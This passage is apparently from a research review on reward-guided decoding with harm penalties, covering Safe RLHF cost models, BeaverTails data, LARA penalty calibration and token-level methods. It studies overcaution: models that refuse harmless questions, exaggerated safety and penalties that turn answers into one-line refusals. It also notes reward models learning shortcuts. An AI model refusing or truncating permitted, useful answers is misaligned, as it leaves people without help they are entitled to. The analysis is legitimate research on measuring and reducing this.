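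Qi and colleagues then tried two ways of using the aligned model for only some of the tokens. One draws the first t tokens from the aligned model and the rest from the reference model. The other draws a token from the aligned model only if the KL divergence at that position exceeds a threshold. On 1,000 prompts, both achieved higher reward for the same total drift than mixing the models at every token. Qi and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because alignment that affects only the opening may improve scores without bringing the whole response closer to what people want.

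They report no response lengths, but both methods should give the aligned model less direct influence on when the response ends. In the earlier example, the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping at each token and the aligned model has a 5% chance. The mean length is 68 tokens if the aligned model writes only the first ten and the reference model writes the rest, compared with 20 if the aligned model writes everything. The aligned model could still shorten a response by opening with a word such as "Sorry", because the reference model would then probably complete a short refusal.

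The threshold could remove even more of the influence. Raising the chance of stopping at each token from 1% to 5% cuts mean length from 100 tokens to 20, but the difference between the two distributions is only 0.04 nats per token. A threshold above 0.04 nats would filter out that difference.

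## Safe RLHF's cost model: how a harm penalty can shorten answers

Most of the reward models discussed so far give one score for overall quality. Safe RLHF, a training method from Peking University, scores helpfulness and harm separately and subtracts a multiple of the harm score from the reward. Chittepu and colleagues applied this idea to decoding and trained their reward and cost models on data from the same Peking University group. If a harm penalty makes guided answers short, part of the reason is probably how short answers were rated for helpfulness and harm in those data.

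### Two rankings of the same answers

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gives such answers, responded to each question several times. The larger version of the dataset has 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs for 16,851 questions.

Annotators first checked each pair against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a step-by-step recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness.

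The harmlessness ranking must place every safe answer above every harmful one, so a one-line refusal ranks above a long, useful answer with a single risky sentence. Annotators agreed on 82% of the safety labels but only 61% of the harmlessness comparisons. Because the comparisons are less consistent, a cost model may have trouble learning that a careful explanation can be as safe as a refusal.

### Reward, cost and net reward

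Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. Its loss on a pair of answers, where A is the more harmful one, is

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A · C(A)) − log σ(s_B · C(B))

Here s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two give the cost a fixed zero point, which a reward model lacks. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the answer is harmful, a cost of 0 to a 50% chance, and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance. In the first round of training, the cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74.5% of pairs correctly.

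The net reward is

r(y) − λ · c(y)

A negative cost raises the net reward. With λ = 2, an answer with a cost of −2 gains four points, so a clear refusal adds to the reward as well as avoiding a penalty.

Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training to keep the average cost below a limit. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, so answers had to be clearly safe on average. Three rounds reduced the share of harmful answers on the test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful than Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues also tried fixed values of λ from 0.01 to 100. Values of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and values of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Even λ = 1 and λ = 2 gave a worse trade-off than adjusting λ during training.

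### The three answers with a harm penalty

The three-answer example from the first section shows how the penalty can affect length. The 12-token answer is now a refusal with a cost of −2, the 80-token answer is plain with a cost of 0, and the 250-token answer is detailed with a cost of 2. The reference probabilities are still 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and w = 1. All the numbers are invented.

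| Harm penalty λ | Refusal | Plain answer | Detailed answer | Mean reward | Mean cost | Mean length (tokens) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 41% | 56% | 1.54 | 1.07 | 174 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.20 | 0.40 | 124 | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 61% | 11% | 0.84 | −0.33 | 80 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 77% | 23% | 1% | 0.24 | −1.52 | 29 | 1.32 |

At λ = 0.5 the penalty exactly cancels the differences in reward, so the guided model is the same as the reference model. At λ = 1 the mean length is less than half the length without a penalty, and at λ = 2 the guided model mostly refuses.

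Differentiating the whole-answer solution with respect to λ gives the general rule:

rate of change of mean length = −w · covariance of length and cost

The covariance is taken over answers to the same prompt under the guided distribution. In the example it is about 94 at λ = 0, so a small increase in λ reduces the mean length at a rate of about 94 tokens per unit of λ. If cost were uncorrelated with length, a small change in λ would not change the mean length.

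Answers can get shorter without more refusals. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, splits a difference in mean length into the parts due to the refusal rate, the length of refusals and the length of all other answers. In that study, the length of the other answers accounted for 98% to 100% of the difference. In our example, a moderate penalty (λ = 1) shortens answers mostly by removing detail, with plain answers replacing detailed ones accounting for 55% of the shortening from λ = 0. With a heavy penalty (λ = 2), refusals account for 85% of the shortening from λ = 0.

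The refusal's negative cost also shortens answers. If the refusal had a cost of 0 instead of −2, it would make up only 6% of answers at λ = 2, and the mean length would be 80 tokens instead of 29. Even a very large λ would leave the mean at 76, because the plain answer would be just as safe and more helpful. Treating all negative costs as zero would therefore protect short, plain answers from losing out to refusals, but it would not protect a useful answer that the cost model wrongly scores above zero.

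### The end token

A token-level decoder can also shorten an answer by stopping it early. The rule from Controlled Decoding multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(w · V), where V is now the expected net reward of the finished answer. Assume that every token that continues the answer has the same value, V_continue, and that ending now has the value V_stop. The probability of continuing is then the reference model's probability times exp(w · V_continue), up to the common normalising constant. Dividing the probability of stopping by the probability of continuing gives

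guided odds of stopping = reference odds × exp(w · (V_stop − V_continue))

With a gap of 1 point in favour of stopping and w = 2, the odds of stopping rise by a factor of e², or 7.4. A 2% chance of stopping becomes 13%, as the odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.151. If the gap and the reference model's 2% chance both stay constant, the mean remaining length falls from 50 tokens to just under 8.

This too is an illustration. The gap is 1 at every step if each extra token lowers the net reward of the finished answer by 0.02 points, because the reference model would write 50 more tokens on average. For the same net reward and the same w, the whole-answer solution gives a 5.8% chance of stopping at each step and a mean of 17 tokens. Token-level guidance shortens the answer more because its forecast is based on the unguided model writing the rest, although the guided model will stop much sooner.

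The harm penalty enters through the gap, which is the change in expected reward from stopping minus λ times the change in expected cost. If stopping lowers both expected reward and expected cost by one point, the gap is λ − 1. With w = 2, the mean remaining length is then 363 tokens at λ = 0, 50 at λ = 1, 8 at λ = 2 and 2 at λ = 3. A small increase in λ can therefore change this decoder's output from rambling answers to ones that break off almost at once.

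In practice, the gap between stopping and continuing varies from token to token. It probably favors stopping right after a complete refusal and continuing when an explanation is half finished. Stopping is also less likely than the formula suggests, because some continuations are better than others and the exponential gives extra weight to the best ones. ARGS uses scores for unfinished text instead of the forecasts, so the gap may reflect scoring errors as much as any real difference in harm.

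### Fewer places to be harmful

One reason for length and cost to rise together is that a single harmful passage makes the whole answer harmful. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a ten-sentence answer would be harmful about 40% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer about 64%.

Dai and colleagues give a real example in which the model from their first round was asked about the ideal murder weapon. It declined in a 21-word sentence, then described what kinds of weapon a killer might use. The answer would have been harmless if it had ended after the first sentence.

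Longer answers also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, as *TRACE* (2026) points out for detectors that monitor text as a model writes it. A cost model that scores only finished answers can have a similar problem if it reacts to individual words. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that the Safe RLHF cost model often gives harmless answers a high cost because they contain sensitive words. This could penalize useful answers on sensitive topics more than refusals, because useful answers can hardly avoid such words. On one set of answers, the paper's own cost model marked 898 as safe, and an expert agreed on 842. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 230 as safe, and the expert agreed on 217. It therefore scored at least 625 answers as harmful that the expert considered safe. The paper promotes a competing cost model and used that method's own answers for this test, so the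 gap may be smaller elsewhere.

Some measures of harm can fall as answers get longer. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) asked for insults at different lengths and found average toxicity of 0.478 for answers of about 20 words, 0.463 for about 74 words and 0.382 for about 528 words. A score for the tone of a whole text may fall when milder sentences surround an insult, whereas one risky passage is enough for an answer to be labeled harmful in BeaverTails. Whether length is a disadvantage depends on which kind of score the cost model resembles.

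### Short refusals

Refusals can link length and cost even if the sentences in longer answers are no riskier. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports median lengths of 2,787 characters for full answers, 2,227 for partial refusals and 48 for full refusals. A penalty that makes a model refuse more often would therefore sharply lower its mean response length, even if its other answers stayed the same.

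Among refusals, length seems to matter little for harm scores. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals from three versions of a language model trained on different kinds of safety answers. The mean lengths were 17, 26 and 71 words, and the mean harm scores were 1.09, 1.05 and 1.09 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across all 998 refusals, length and harm had a weak positive correlation of 0.21. In a separate test, a terse refusal and one padded with empty phrases both received the safest score.

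The scores came from an AI judge, not the Safe RLHF cost model. If the cost model behaves similarly, a harm penalty favours refusals but has little effect on their length, which would depend mainly on how long the reference model's refusals tend to be and on the reward.

### A larger penalty also means stronger guidance

Raising λ changes which answers get the highest net reward, and it usually also strengthens the guidance. With w fixed, the output tends to move further from the reference model when the net reward varies more across answers. If reward and cost are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation, the net reward's standard deviation is √(1 + λ²) times that of the reward alone. At λ = 2 this factor is about 2.2, so the same w allows much larger changes in the probabilities.

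*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect by splitting the optimal solution into two steps. The first is ordinary guidance by the reward, with KL coefficient β. The second guides the resulting model by safety, with KL coefficient β/λ. A larger λ lowers the KL penalty for moving away from the reward-guided model in the second step. In the three-answer example at λ = 2, this step multiplies the refusal's weight by 55 and the detailed answer's weight by 0.018.

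Safe RLHF mostly avoids this side effect in training. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost, then divide the combined training loss by 1 + λ. Apart from PPO's technical details and an added term that imitates earlier training data, training therefore maximises the average of

(r − λ · c) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(guided probability / reference probability)

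The weights on reward and harmlessness always add up to 1, so a larger λ shifts weight from reward to harmlessness. With this division, and w still at 1, the example's mean length at λ = 2 is 80 tokens instead of 29. The mean stays above 48 tokens however large λ becomes, whereas without the division it approaches the 12 tokens of the refusal.

Chittepu and colleagues pass r − λc to the decoder without dividing it by 1 + λ. Unless w falls as λ rises, a larger harm penalty also weakens the reference model's influence. The formula for Dai and colleagues' fixed-penalty runs also omits the division. If those runs all used the same β, the largest penalties may have hurt helpfulness partly because they strengthened guidance overall. An experiment could separate the effect of the harm penalty from that of stronger guidance by dividing the net reward by 1 + λ, or by choosing w to keep the KL divergence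 the same at every λ.

### When a harm penalty should not shorten answers

On an ordinary request, such as a recipe for bread, every likely answer should have about the same cost. The penalty then shifts all the net rewards by about the same amount and cancels out, provided individual words don't distort the cost model's scores. A penalty also can't shorten answers much if the reference model almost never refuses, especially with best-of-N at small N.

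A harm penalty should lengthen answers when the safest answer is long. If a person mentions self-harm, a one-line refusal could be more dangerous than a calm explanation that includes a way to get help. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images. Under its scoring instructions, a simple refusal gets 0 for harmlessness, and scores of 2 or 3 require a detailed explanation with clear reasoning.

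A cost model trained on such scores would probably favour longer answers. If the detailed answer in the example had a cost of −2 and the other two a cost of 0, raising λ from 0 to 1 would raise the average answer length from 174 to 233 tokens. A larger λ can also make the decoder continue instead of choosing the end token if the cost model scores abrupt answers as more harmful, because stopping early then raises the expected cost.

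Preference data can therefore make answers longer or shorter. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2024) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made answers clearly longer than the starting model's, but that training on safety preferences easily led to stock refusals. The paper attributes both results to reward models that learn a shortcut from a single score per answer. Its proposed reward model gives feedback in words instead, which reduced both problems.

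### Refusals and lengths after safety training

Safe RLHF provides little direct evidence on response length. Dai and colleagues report no mean lengths. Ji and colleagues report a mean of 61 words for answers in the smaller version of their dataset, but one cannot tell from an overall mean whether safe answers are shorter than harmful ones.

In Dai and colleagues' sample answers, the model trained with Safe RLHF sometimes writes much less than Alpaca-7B and sometimes about as much. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, Alpaca-7B gives about 97 words of advice, while the Safe RLHF model declines in 15. Asked how to "get rid of" homeless people, both models write just over 80 words. The paper's five sample refusals from the final model range from about 50 to 130 words, and most of them explain the refusal at length or offer general advice. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate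 particular points, but the examples show that a model trained with a strong harm penalty can still write long refusals.

The evidence that safety training makes models evasive is better, though mostly qualitative. Ji and colleagues also trained a model on the HH data, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They observed that models trained this way often declined to answer or gave too little detail. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several chat models released in 2023 that refused innocent questions because they contained words such as "kill". It warns against blaming the training method itself, because developers' aims and separate safety filters affect refusals too.

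Wachi and colleagues write that Safe RLHF often leads to exaggerated safety, with answers that are harmless but unhelpful. The original evaluation could easily have missed this, because it judged helpfulness and harmlessness on the same provocative prompts. Wachi and colleagues found that judges tend to rate safe answers to such prompts as helpful, so they tested helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 provocative ones. Most versions of their own two-step method did better than Safe RLHF on both tests.

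*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training answers that state a refusal, answers that only explain the problem, and answers that do both. Models trained only on explanations wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests, with comparable safety. The answers that did both were the longest, but they led to almost as many false refusals as the bare statements, so the refusal statement, rather than the length of the training answer, seems to cause most of the false refusals.

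Developers now commonly train on harmless and harmful requests together, but teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can still reduce its compliance with harmless ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with harmless, borderline and harmful prompts for a model from the company Reflection. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later training stage reversed about half of the rise in refusals and most of the fall in compliance.

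Studies of preference data give little direct evidence on how harm relates to length. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and refusing made little difference. That data recorded overall preferences, without separate labels for harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that, in a clinical setting, preferred answers were longer and preference was associated with lower safety scores. This is consistent with longer answers being more harmful, but differences in content could produce the same pattern. The most relevant test for decoding would be to score many answers to each prompt with the cost model and measure how cost varies with length. The public BeaverTails data would make this test easy to start.

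### Captions, where the model cannot refuse

Image captioning is a cleaner test of whether a penalty for mistakes shortens text, because the model cannot refuse. Each object a caption mentions could be wrong, just as each sentence of advice could be harmful. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) uses two rewards. The precision reward favours captions without invented objects, and the recall reward is the share of objects detected in the image that the caption also mentions.

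The language model proposes 30 candidates for each sentence of the caption, and the software keeps the one with the highest combined reward. The paper's w sets the balance between precision and recall, so it is not a reward weight in the sense used so far. The table shows results for the two extremes of w and for unguided greedy decoding, on images from the COCO dataset.

| Model | Guidance | Mean caption length | Invented objects, share of those mentioned | Recall |
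|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None (greedy) | 90.1 | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Precision only | 95.9 | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Recall only | 108.9 | 24.2% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | None (greedy) | 91.6 | 5.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | Precision only | 87.2 | 4.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | Recall only | 92.3 | 6.9% | 74.1% |
| SmolVLM-2 | None (greedy) | 85.9 | 6.1% | 70.2% |
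| SmolVLM-2 | Precision only | 79.3 | 4.3% | 68.0% |
| SmolVLM-2 | Recall only | 84.4 | 7.1% | 73.2% |

For all three models, precision guidance gives shorter captions than recall guidance, by 12% for LLaVA-1.5 and about 6% for the other two. This fits the argument that shorter captions have fewer places to go wrong. Compared with greedy decoding, however, precision guidance shortens captions by 5% for Llama-3.2-Vision and 8% for SmolVLM-2 but lengthens them by 6% for LLaVA-1.5. Guided captions start from random samples, and LLaVA-1.5 used a much higher sampling temperature than the other two, so its comparison with greedy decoding mixes the effects of sampling and guidance.

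Precision guidance cut LLaVA-1.5's share of invented objects by 70% with only a modest change in caption length. Mañas and colleagues reported length partly to rule out captions that avoid mistakes by mentioning hardly any objects. The small change in length suggests that if a harm penalty cuts answers to a small fraction of their usual length, most of the shortening probably comes from refusals or a bias at the end token. But sentence-by-sentence selection never changes the reference model's probability of ending a caption, so ARGS or token-level Controlled Decoding could still shorten captions much more under the same precision reward.

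## Lagrangian Reward Augmentation: calibrating the harm penalty

Safe RLHF adjusts the harm penalty λ during training, which is impossible when the language model stays frozen. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, calculates λ before decoding starts. The developer sets a limit on average cost, and LARA searches for the smallest penalty that meets it. The decoder then uses the net reward r − λc in place of the reward r.

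### From a cost limit to a penalty

LARA adds one condition to the standard objective:

maximise (expected reward) − β · KL(q ‖ p), subject to expected cost ≤ τ

The limit τ applies to the average over all prompts, so a very safe answer to one question can make up for a harmful answer to another. Chittepu and colleagues point out that a limit on average cost can miss rare harms.

Lagrange's method replaces the condition with a charge. Subtracting λ · (expected cost − τ) from the objective makes each unit of cost above the limit reduce the objective by λ. For a fixed λ, this is the standard objective with the net reward in place of the reward, plus the constant λτ. The solution from the first section therefore applies. Each answer's reference probability gets multiplied by exp(w · (r − λc)), and the best achievable value is

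D(λ) = β · (average over prompts of log Z) + λτ

Here Z is the average of exp(w · (r − λc)) over the reference model's answers to a prompt. D is called the dual, and λ is its only variable.

The penalty term is zero or negative for any distribution that meets the limit, so it can't lower the objective. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best value achievable within the limit, whatever λ is. The minimum of D is the tightest such bound. If some distribution is strictly below the limit, this bound is exact, and the λ that minimizes D is the right penalty weight.

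The slope of D shows where the lowest point is. When λ rises slightly, each answer's term in Z changes at a rate of −w · c times its size. The slope of log Z is therefore −w times the mean cost of the guided answers. Multiplying by β cancels w, because β = 1/w, and the term λτ adds τ:

slope of D = τ − expected cost of the guided answers

The slope is negative while the guided answers are too harmful and positive once they are safer than required. Its rate of change in λ is w times the variance of the cost, averaged over prompts, so it never decreases as λ grows, and binary search can find where it crosses zero. The software computes the slope at the middle of an interval, keeps the upper half if the slope is negative and the lower half if it is positive, and repeats. Twenty rounds narrow an interval of length 20 to 0.00002. If the guided answers already meet the limit at λ = 0, LARA applies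 no penalty.

In the previous section's three-answer example, the refusal, the plain answer and the detailed answer have costs of −2, 0 and 2. Suppose that τ = 0 and the search covers λ from 0 to 4. At λ = 2 the mean cost is −1.52, so the penalty is too large. At λ = 1 the mean cost is −0.33, which is still lower than necessary. At λ = 0.5 it is 0.40, which is too high, so the search moves back up and eventually settles at 0.77. Stricter limits give these results at w = 1:

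| Cost limit τ | Harm penalty λ | Share of refusals | Mean reward | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 18% | 1.00 | 99 |
| −1 | 1.49 | 53% | 0.50 | 49 |
| −1.9 | 2.87 | 95% | 0.05 | 15 |

No penalty can meet a limit below −2, because even a model that always refuses has a mean cost of −2. These lengths are calculated from invented numbers, but they show that a small change in the limit can turn answers into refusals.

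### Calibration on sampled answers

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, and used the result as the reference model. For calibration they took 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails training data and sampled 20 answers to each.

The reward and cost models score these 40,000 answers once. For any λ, the software then weights the 20 answers to each prompt by exp(w · (r − λc)), computes their weighted mean cost and averages it over prompts. Trying another λ repeats only this arithmetic and requires no new text.

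Another set of 2,000 prompts would give a slightly different λ. Chittepu and colleagues allow for this with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. They resample the calibration set 10,000 times, calculate λ each time and keep the 97.5th percentile. The whole procedure takes about two minutes.

Chittepu and colleagues intend this margin to protect against differences between the calibration prompts and the ones users send. However, the bootstrap only resamples the calibration data, so it measures chance variation within that data and can't show how far λ would be off for a different kind of prompt. Chittepu and colleagues call the margin a practical heuristic and do not include it in their theoretical guarantee.

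Under the guarantee, the estimated λ approaches the true one as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. At the sample sizes in the experiment, the bound is far too loose to be useful. Even if rewards and costs lay between −1 and 1, with β = 1 and a search only up to λ = 1, the bound would allow an error of about 345 in the slope from using 20 answers per prompt, although the slope itself could never exceed 2. It would allow only about 0.2 more from using 2,000 prompts.

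A more informative check is to run the decoder at the calculated λ and compare its mean cost with τ. Chittepu and colleagues did this for best-of-N. With penalties smaller than the calculated one, the answers exceeded the limit, and with larger ones they met it but lost helpfulness unnecessarily. The larger Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

Best-of-N has no KL coefficient, so a λ calculated for the exact solution g suits best-of-N only if N and β give similar amounts of guidance. Chittepu and colleagues recommend setting N to at least the number of answers per prompt used in calibration. With fewer candidates, best-of-N can't move as far from the reference model as the calibration assumed, and the calculated λ may be too small.

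### As the limit gets stricter

Chittepu and colleagues also varied the limit for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20:

| Cost limit τ | Harm penalty λ | Measured mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.5 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.5 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5 | no solution | – |

The measured cost meets every limit that has a solution. For limits between −3.5 and −4.25, it is 0.13 to 0.14 lower than necessary, probably in part because the calibration uses the 97.5th percentile. At −3.5, for example, best-of-20 would have met the limit without a penalty, but the calibration still gave a small one.

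The penalty λ rises steeply near the end of the table. Moving the limit from −4 to −4.25 nearly triples λ, and moving it to −4.5 multiplies λ by another ten while lowering the measured cost by only 0.14. A one-point advantage in helpfulness outweighs a cost disadvantage of up to 1.65 at λ = 0.605, but only up to 0.06 at λ = 17.373.

The harm penalty is extreme at λ = 17.373. Suppose one answer has a cost 0.1 lower than another, while the other has a reward 1.7 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers should find the first answer less harmful 52% of the time and the second more helpful 85% of the time, yet best-of-20 picks the first. In effect, it chooses the least harmful of its 20 candidates and uses helpfulness only to decide near-ties. If the least harmful candidate is usually a one-line refusal, most answers will be short.

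The limit of −5 has no solution because selection can't lower the cost below that of the safest candidate. With 20 candidates per prompt, the average cost of the safest ones is probably not far below −4.52. In the calibration, the slope would stay negative however large λ became, and the binary search would run to the top of its interval. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) criticises Lagrangian methods more generally for struggling to balance reward against meeting a safety limit.

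These limits are hard to translate into actual harm. Chittepu and colleagues set τ to −4 for Llama and to 0.8 for a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, because the Llama reference model already had a low expected cost. On the scale of Safe RLHF's cost model, a cost of −4 corresponds to a 2% chance that an answer is harmful, and 0.8 to a 69% chance. These percentages may not apply here, because Chittepu and colleagues describe training their cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. Unless they used safety labels to fix the zero point, τ is meaningful only relative to the costs of the reference model's own answers.

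The results fit this reading. With no penalty, best-of-20 had a mean cost of −3.503, which would mean about a 3% chance of harm on Safe RLHF's scale. Yet Chittepu and colleagues describe its answers as highly harmful according to a separate cost model. The arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the calculated λ, since a constant added to every cost and to τ cancels out. But it means a developer has to look at the answers behind the scores to choose τ sensibly.

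### The comparison on BeaverTails

The main comparison used 1,024 prompts from the BeaverTails test set. Chittepu and colleagues ran best-of-20 and three token-level methods (ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q) with λ set to 0, the calibrated value of 0.6, and a deliberately excessive value of 2. The token-level methods all used w = 2 and considered the 50 most likely tokens at each step.

The comparison also included the unguided reference model and two methods that retrain it, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. SafeDPO applies DPO to preference data modified to account for safety. Two 7B models from the Safe RLHF group scored the answers, one for helpfulness and one for harm.

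Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4o-mini also rated it highest. Best-of-20 at λ = 0.6 was the best method that left the language model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. At λ = 0, Best-of-20's answers were highly harmful, and at λ = 2 it lost helpfulness for little gain in harmlessness. All the token-level methods were more harmless than the reference model but less helpful. CD-Q was the most harmless of them, and its harmlessness rose with λ.

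The token-level methods also need more training than best-of-N. Besides a reward model and a cost model, PARGS needs a version of each for prefixes, and CD-Q needs one model to predict the final reward and another to predict the final cost.

LARA's guarantee covers only methods that sample whole answers. The slope equals τ minus the expected cost of the exact solution g, and a token-level decoder follows a different distribution with a different expected cost, so a λ of 0.6 may be too small or too large for it. For example, if ARGS is already safer than required at λ = 0, its right penalty is zero.

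*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes a related problem in fine-tuning, where solving the dual once does not give the optimal trained model. Its method therefore alternates between updating the model and updating λ. For a frozen model, one could similarly run the token-level decoder on calibration prompts at several values of λ and measure the cost each time. This would be slower than LARA because each λ would require generating new text.

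### Helpfulness without a harm penalty

The results at λ = 0 matter most for explaining the lost helpfulness, because the decoder then follows the helpfulness reward alone. If helpfulness dropped only at higher λ, the harm penalty would be the obvious cause. Chittepu and colleagues plot the scores but don't tabulate them. They write that all the token-level methods fell below the reference model on helpfulness, with no exception for λ = 0. Taken literally, this means that steering towards helpfulness made the answers less helpful, so the harm penalty can't explain the whole loss.

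With the same reward and no penalty, best-of-20 chose highly harmful answers, as expected when many prompts ask for something dangerous and the reward favours complying. Token-level guidance should have moved the answers in the same direction if its scores had tracked the reward, but according to the same general description, the answers became both less harmful and less helpful.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute the differences between the token-level methods to how each one scores prefixes. They consider CD-Q's prediction of the final reward more principled than the scores that ARGS and PARGS use.

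This is a reasonable account of why CD-Q did best, but it doesn't explain why CD-Q was also less helpful than no guidance. It also isn't obvious why inaccurate scores would make answers safer. They might do so by making the text incoherent, since incoherent instructions for a crime are less dangerous.

### Was the guidance too strong?

Chittepu and colleagues tried only one reward weight, w = 2, for the token-level methods, so damaged text is a real possibility. Xu and colleagues found that ARGS produced gibberish in longer answers at w = 1.5, so they reduced its weight to 0.4. The same weight may not have the same effect with a different reward model, but w = 2 is high enough to be a concern.

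Considering 50 tokens at each step could make the problem worse. Suppose each candidate's score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The largest error in a candidate's favour then averages 1.5 points among 10 candidates and 2.2 among 50. At w = 2, an error of that size multiplies the token's probability, before rescaling, by about 22 with 10 candidates and about 90 with 50.

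A harm penalty adds the errors of a second scorer. If these errors are as large as the first scorer's and independent of them, the factor for 50 candidates grows to about 190 at λ = 0.6 and 23,000 at λ = 2. Unlikely tokens would then appear regularly, and each would become part of the prefix for all later tokens.

The evidence on the effect of the number of candidates is mixed. In Rashid and colleagues' sweep, PARGS did much worse at w = 2 with 15 candidates than with 10, while Khanov and colleagues saw little difference between 10 and 40 with ARGS. Rerunning the BeaverTails comparison with a weight of 0.25 or 0.5 would be a simple test of whether guidance was too strong. If it was, helpfulness at λ = 0 should recover as the weight falls.

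### Were the answers too short?

Terse answers would also fit the overall pattern. But a harm penalty can't cause refusals at λ = 0, so if answers were already short there, the likely cause is a scoring error that favours the end token.

ARGS could make such an error because its effect on length can depend on the scores' arbitrary zero point. An example is the earlier extreme case, but with a cost model that gives every unfinished answer a score of zero, no helpfulness reward, and a reference model that has a 1% chance of stopping at each token.

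For Llama, finished answers have a harm score of about −3.5, so at λ = 0.6 the penalty adds 2.1 points for stopping. With w = 2, this raises the chance of stopping from 1% to 40% and cuts the mean length from 100 tokens to between two and three. For Qwen, the calibrated λ was 2. If finished answers have a harm score of around 0.8, the limit that Chittepu and colleagues chose, the penalty subtracts 1.6 points for stopping, and the mean length would rise to about 2,400 tokens without a cap.

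Real scores for unfinished text are unlikely to be this extreme, but a milder version of the same problem would still shorten ARGS's answers for Llama and lengthen them for Qwen as λ rises. CD-Q should show no such difference, because a constant cancels when the scorer predicts the final cost. Measuring answer lengths for both models would test this prediction.

The software can produce short answers. Chittepu and colleagues ran ARGS and PARGS with the decoding code that Rashid and colleagues had released. Their printed algorithm never stops early, but their sample answers vary in length. For a question about the Monkey King, ARGS wrote 24 words, Controlled Decoding 60 and PARGS 64, all in complete sentences. The code therefore seems to stop early, or at least to remove whatever follows the end token.

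Chittepu and colleagues' paper, revised in October 2026, includes no response lengths, sample answers or link to code for LARA, so there is no direct evidence that the answers in the BeaverTails comparison were short. Excessive guidance with unreliable scores seems the more likely explanation for the loss at λ = 0, because it requires no particular bias at the end token. Terseness may still have contributed at higher λ, where the penalty favors refusals. Excessive guidance should produce incoherent answers of almost any length, while terseness should produce fluent answers that end early.

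Most of what you need to replicate the work is public, including the prompts, the two scoring models, the Safe RLHF training code and the decoding code for ARGS and PARGS. CD-Q is harder to reproduce because it had no public implementation. Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own with help from language models and then checked it.

### Which token-level method is best?

Rashid and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with PARGS first, ARGS second and Controlled Decoding third on all three text-generation tasks. They used the CD-FUDGE version of Controlled Decoding because, they said, it performs about as well as CD-Q. The two scorers are about equally accurate on the HH data, but CD-Q was much less noisy in Mudgal and colleagues' length experiment.

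The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the differences on dialogue were weak. On HH, the dataset most similar to BeaverTails, PARGS had no statistically significant lead over Controlled Decoding (p = 0.20) or ARGS. Its leads were significant on Reddit summaries and on the general instructions in UltraFeedback. In a human evaluation on UltraFeedback prompts, PARGS won 50% of its comparisons with Controlled Decoding and lost 30%, but there were only 20 comparisons.

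The rewards also differ between the tasks. A summary has little scope for harm, and Rashid and colleagues scored every answer with a single reward. On BeaverTails, a decoder has to predict both helpfulness and harm, and the opening words may decide whether the answer complies or refuses. CD-Q might do better there because its scores account for how an opening is likely to continue. The small size of Rashid and colleagues' reward model on HH could matter too.

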